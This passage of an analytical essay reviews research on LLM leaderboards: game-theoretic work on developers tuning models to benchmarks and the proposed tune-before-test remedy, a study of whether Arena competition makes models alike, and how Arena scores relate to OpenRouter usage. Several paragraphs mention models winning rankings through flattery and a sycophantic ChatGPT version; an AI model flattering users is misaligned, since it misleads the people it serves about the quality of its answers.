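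Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium. But the theorem is conditional, and showing that the condition fails for a given leaderboard would require estimates of real rewards and costs. It probably fails most easily where scores are close together and first place is worth far more than second. They mention MMLU, on which the leading models all do well, and tests so hard that every model does badly. If rewards fell gradually from one rank to the next, developers would have less reason to tune their models to gain one more place.

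### Tuning every model before the test

The proposed remedy is tune-before-test, in which the organiser fine-tunes every submitted model on the same task data before testing it. A developer that has already prepared for the test gains less from it, because its rivals now get similar preparation. Since further tuning brings diminishing returns, a developer would need a lot more of it to overtake the others. Linzen had also wanted to compare models on equal terms, but by equalising their pretraining data.

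Chen and colleagues prove that more tuning by the organiser never makes overtaking easier. To illustrate the size of the effect, they trained five Qwen2.5 models, with half a billion to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They then fitted a curve to each model's accuracy during training. Without tuning by the organiser, 18 extra training steps would be enough to change the ranking. If the organiser first trained every model for 3,000 steps (24,000 examples), a developer would need at least 384,668 more.

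The direction of this result is believable, but the second number is an extrapolation. The training runs stopped at 3,000 steps, and the number comes from extending the curves to more than a hundred times that length. The experiment also used size as a stand-in for quality and compared only models from one family, which had received similar earlier training. Models from competing companies differ in many other ways, and their curves might cross.

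Arena would have trouble adopting tune-before-test because the organiser must be able to fine-tune every entrant, and companies with closed models may not allow it. A deeper problem is that the game treats "quality" as a single number, and if models have several abilities, the benchmark's weights decide how much each one counts. A test that gives weight to flattery would count flattery as quality, so tune-before-test could produce a stable ranking that is correct by that standard but favours models that flatter. You-Rank-We-Rank, which makes providers rank their own models in advance, has the same limit because it removes gains from luck but not the influence of voters' tastes.

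Chen and colleagues name two other limits: tuning every model costs money, and the final score may partly reflect how well a model adapts to new training, while a buyer wants to know how well it works as supplied. Measuring adaptability could be an advantage for someone who plans to fine-tune the model anyway.

### Do leaderboards make models alike?

If every provider aims at the same ranking, they might all make very similar models, leaving users with less choice however good the top model was. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) examined this possibility in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, using a theoretical model and Arena's records of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026.

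In their theory, each provider divides its investment among several abilities to win as many comparisons as it can. Providers with similar methods and costs tend to build similar models. If one is much better at improving mathematics and another at improving writing, each may specialise. But in one of their examples, two providers with very different methods build models with almost identical mixtures of abilities, because the ranking gives 65% of the weight to one ability and both concentrate on it.

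To look for this in practice, Raman and colleagues took each provider's best model and compared its scores in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. They subtracted the provider's overall strength and the average for each category to see where a provider was unusually strong or weak. Google and Meta tended to do relatively well in creative writing and long conversations but relatively badly in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong at following instructions. Of 104 combinations of provider and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter.

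Those lasting differences are the best evidence against sameness. Raman and colleagues also report that the average similarity between providers' profiles was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 they got by shuffling the scores among providers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting the category averages removes whatever all the providers have in common. If every model were the same apart from noise, the result would also be close to the shuffled one.

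Providers did catch up where they were behind. Raman and colleagues studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 providers replaced its top model. For every extra ten points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one gained 4.8 points more there. Some of this could be due to chance, because an unluckily low score for the old model exaggerates both its gap and the new model's gain. To estimate how large this effect might be, they randomly split a set of 116,257 battles in half and compared the two halves, in which no model had changed. Chance alone produced about one point of apparent catching up per ten points of gap, far less than the 4.8 seen when models were replaced.

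The leading models also drew closer together overall. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. Arena listed many more models by the end, which by itself brings fiftieth place closer to first. The number of providers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold.

The claim that leaderboards make models alike is therefore too broad. Voters now prefer different providers' models at more similar rates, and providers specialise less than they did at the peak, but their models do not all have the same mix of strengths. The data can't separate the effect of leaderboards from that of competition for customers, which would also push companies to fix weak points. Votes that only compare models with one another also would not reveal a trait that all the models had learned, such as an ingratiating manner.

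A leaderboard's organiser has some influence over how similar models become, through the choice of ranking method. Raman and colleagues cite Donahue and Raghavan (2026), who found that ranking by ordinary win rate can encourage similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage specialised ones.

### From rank to use

Raman and colleagues also compared Arena scores with usage on the OpenRouter marketplace. They had daily figures for 408 models from January 2025 to September 2026 and could match 213 of them to models on Arena. Those 213 accounted for 71% of the traffic, measured in tokens. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the tokens.

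This loosely connects votes to choices people make in their own work, often with their own money. A model 150 points behind the leader still wins about 30% of its battles against the leader. In November 2026 a model only 41 points behind could rank anywhere from 13th to 34th, so the 150-point band covers far more than the top twenty. The figure suggests that customers mostly avoid models that voters consistently dislike, but not that the first-placed model serves them better than the fifteenth.

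Usage also spread out. Raman and colleagues measured this with the effective number of models:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σ s²

The effective number of models is 1/Σs², where s is each model's share of the tokens. Two models with equal shares give an effective number of 2, while an 80/20 split gives 1.47. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models on OpenRouter grew 2.4-fold and the effective number of providers 2.7-fold. Customers spread out instead of gathering around the leader, as one would expect them to do if a higher rank meant a more useful model for everyone. They may have found that different models suited different jobs. They may also have wanted lower prices, or found the leading models so similar that the choice hardly mattered.

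Usage is an imperfect sign of usefulness. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's language model traffic, and software chooses the model for some of its requests. People can keep using something that serves them badly, as some of ChatGPT's users might have done if OpenAI had kept the sycophantic version. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that differences in Arena scores do not necessarily lead to different outcomes for users.

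Evidence about outcomes would have to come from checking the results of the work, such as whether the program ran, the patient understood the advice, or the report contained false figures. Arena has begun to collect some of this evidence for agents in its Alignment Index.
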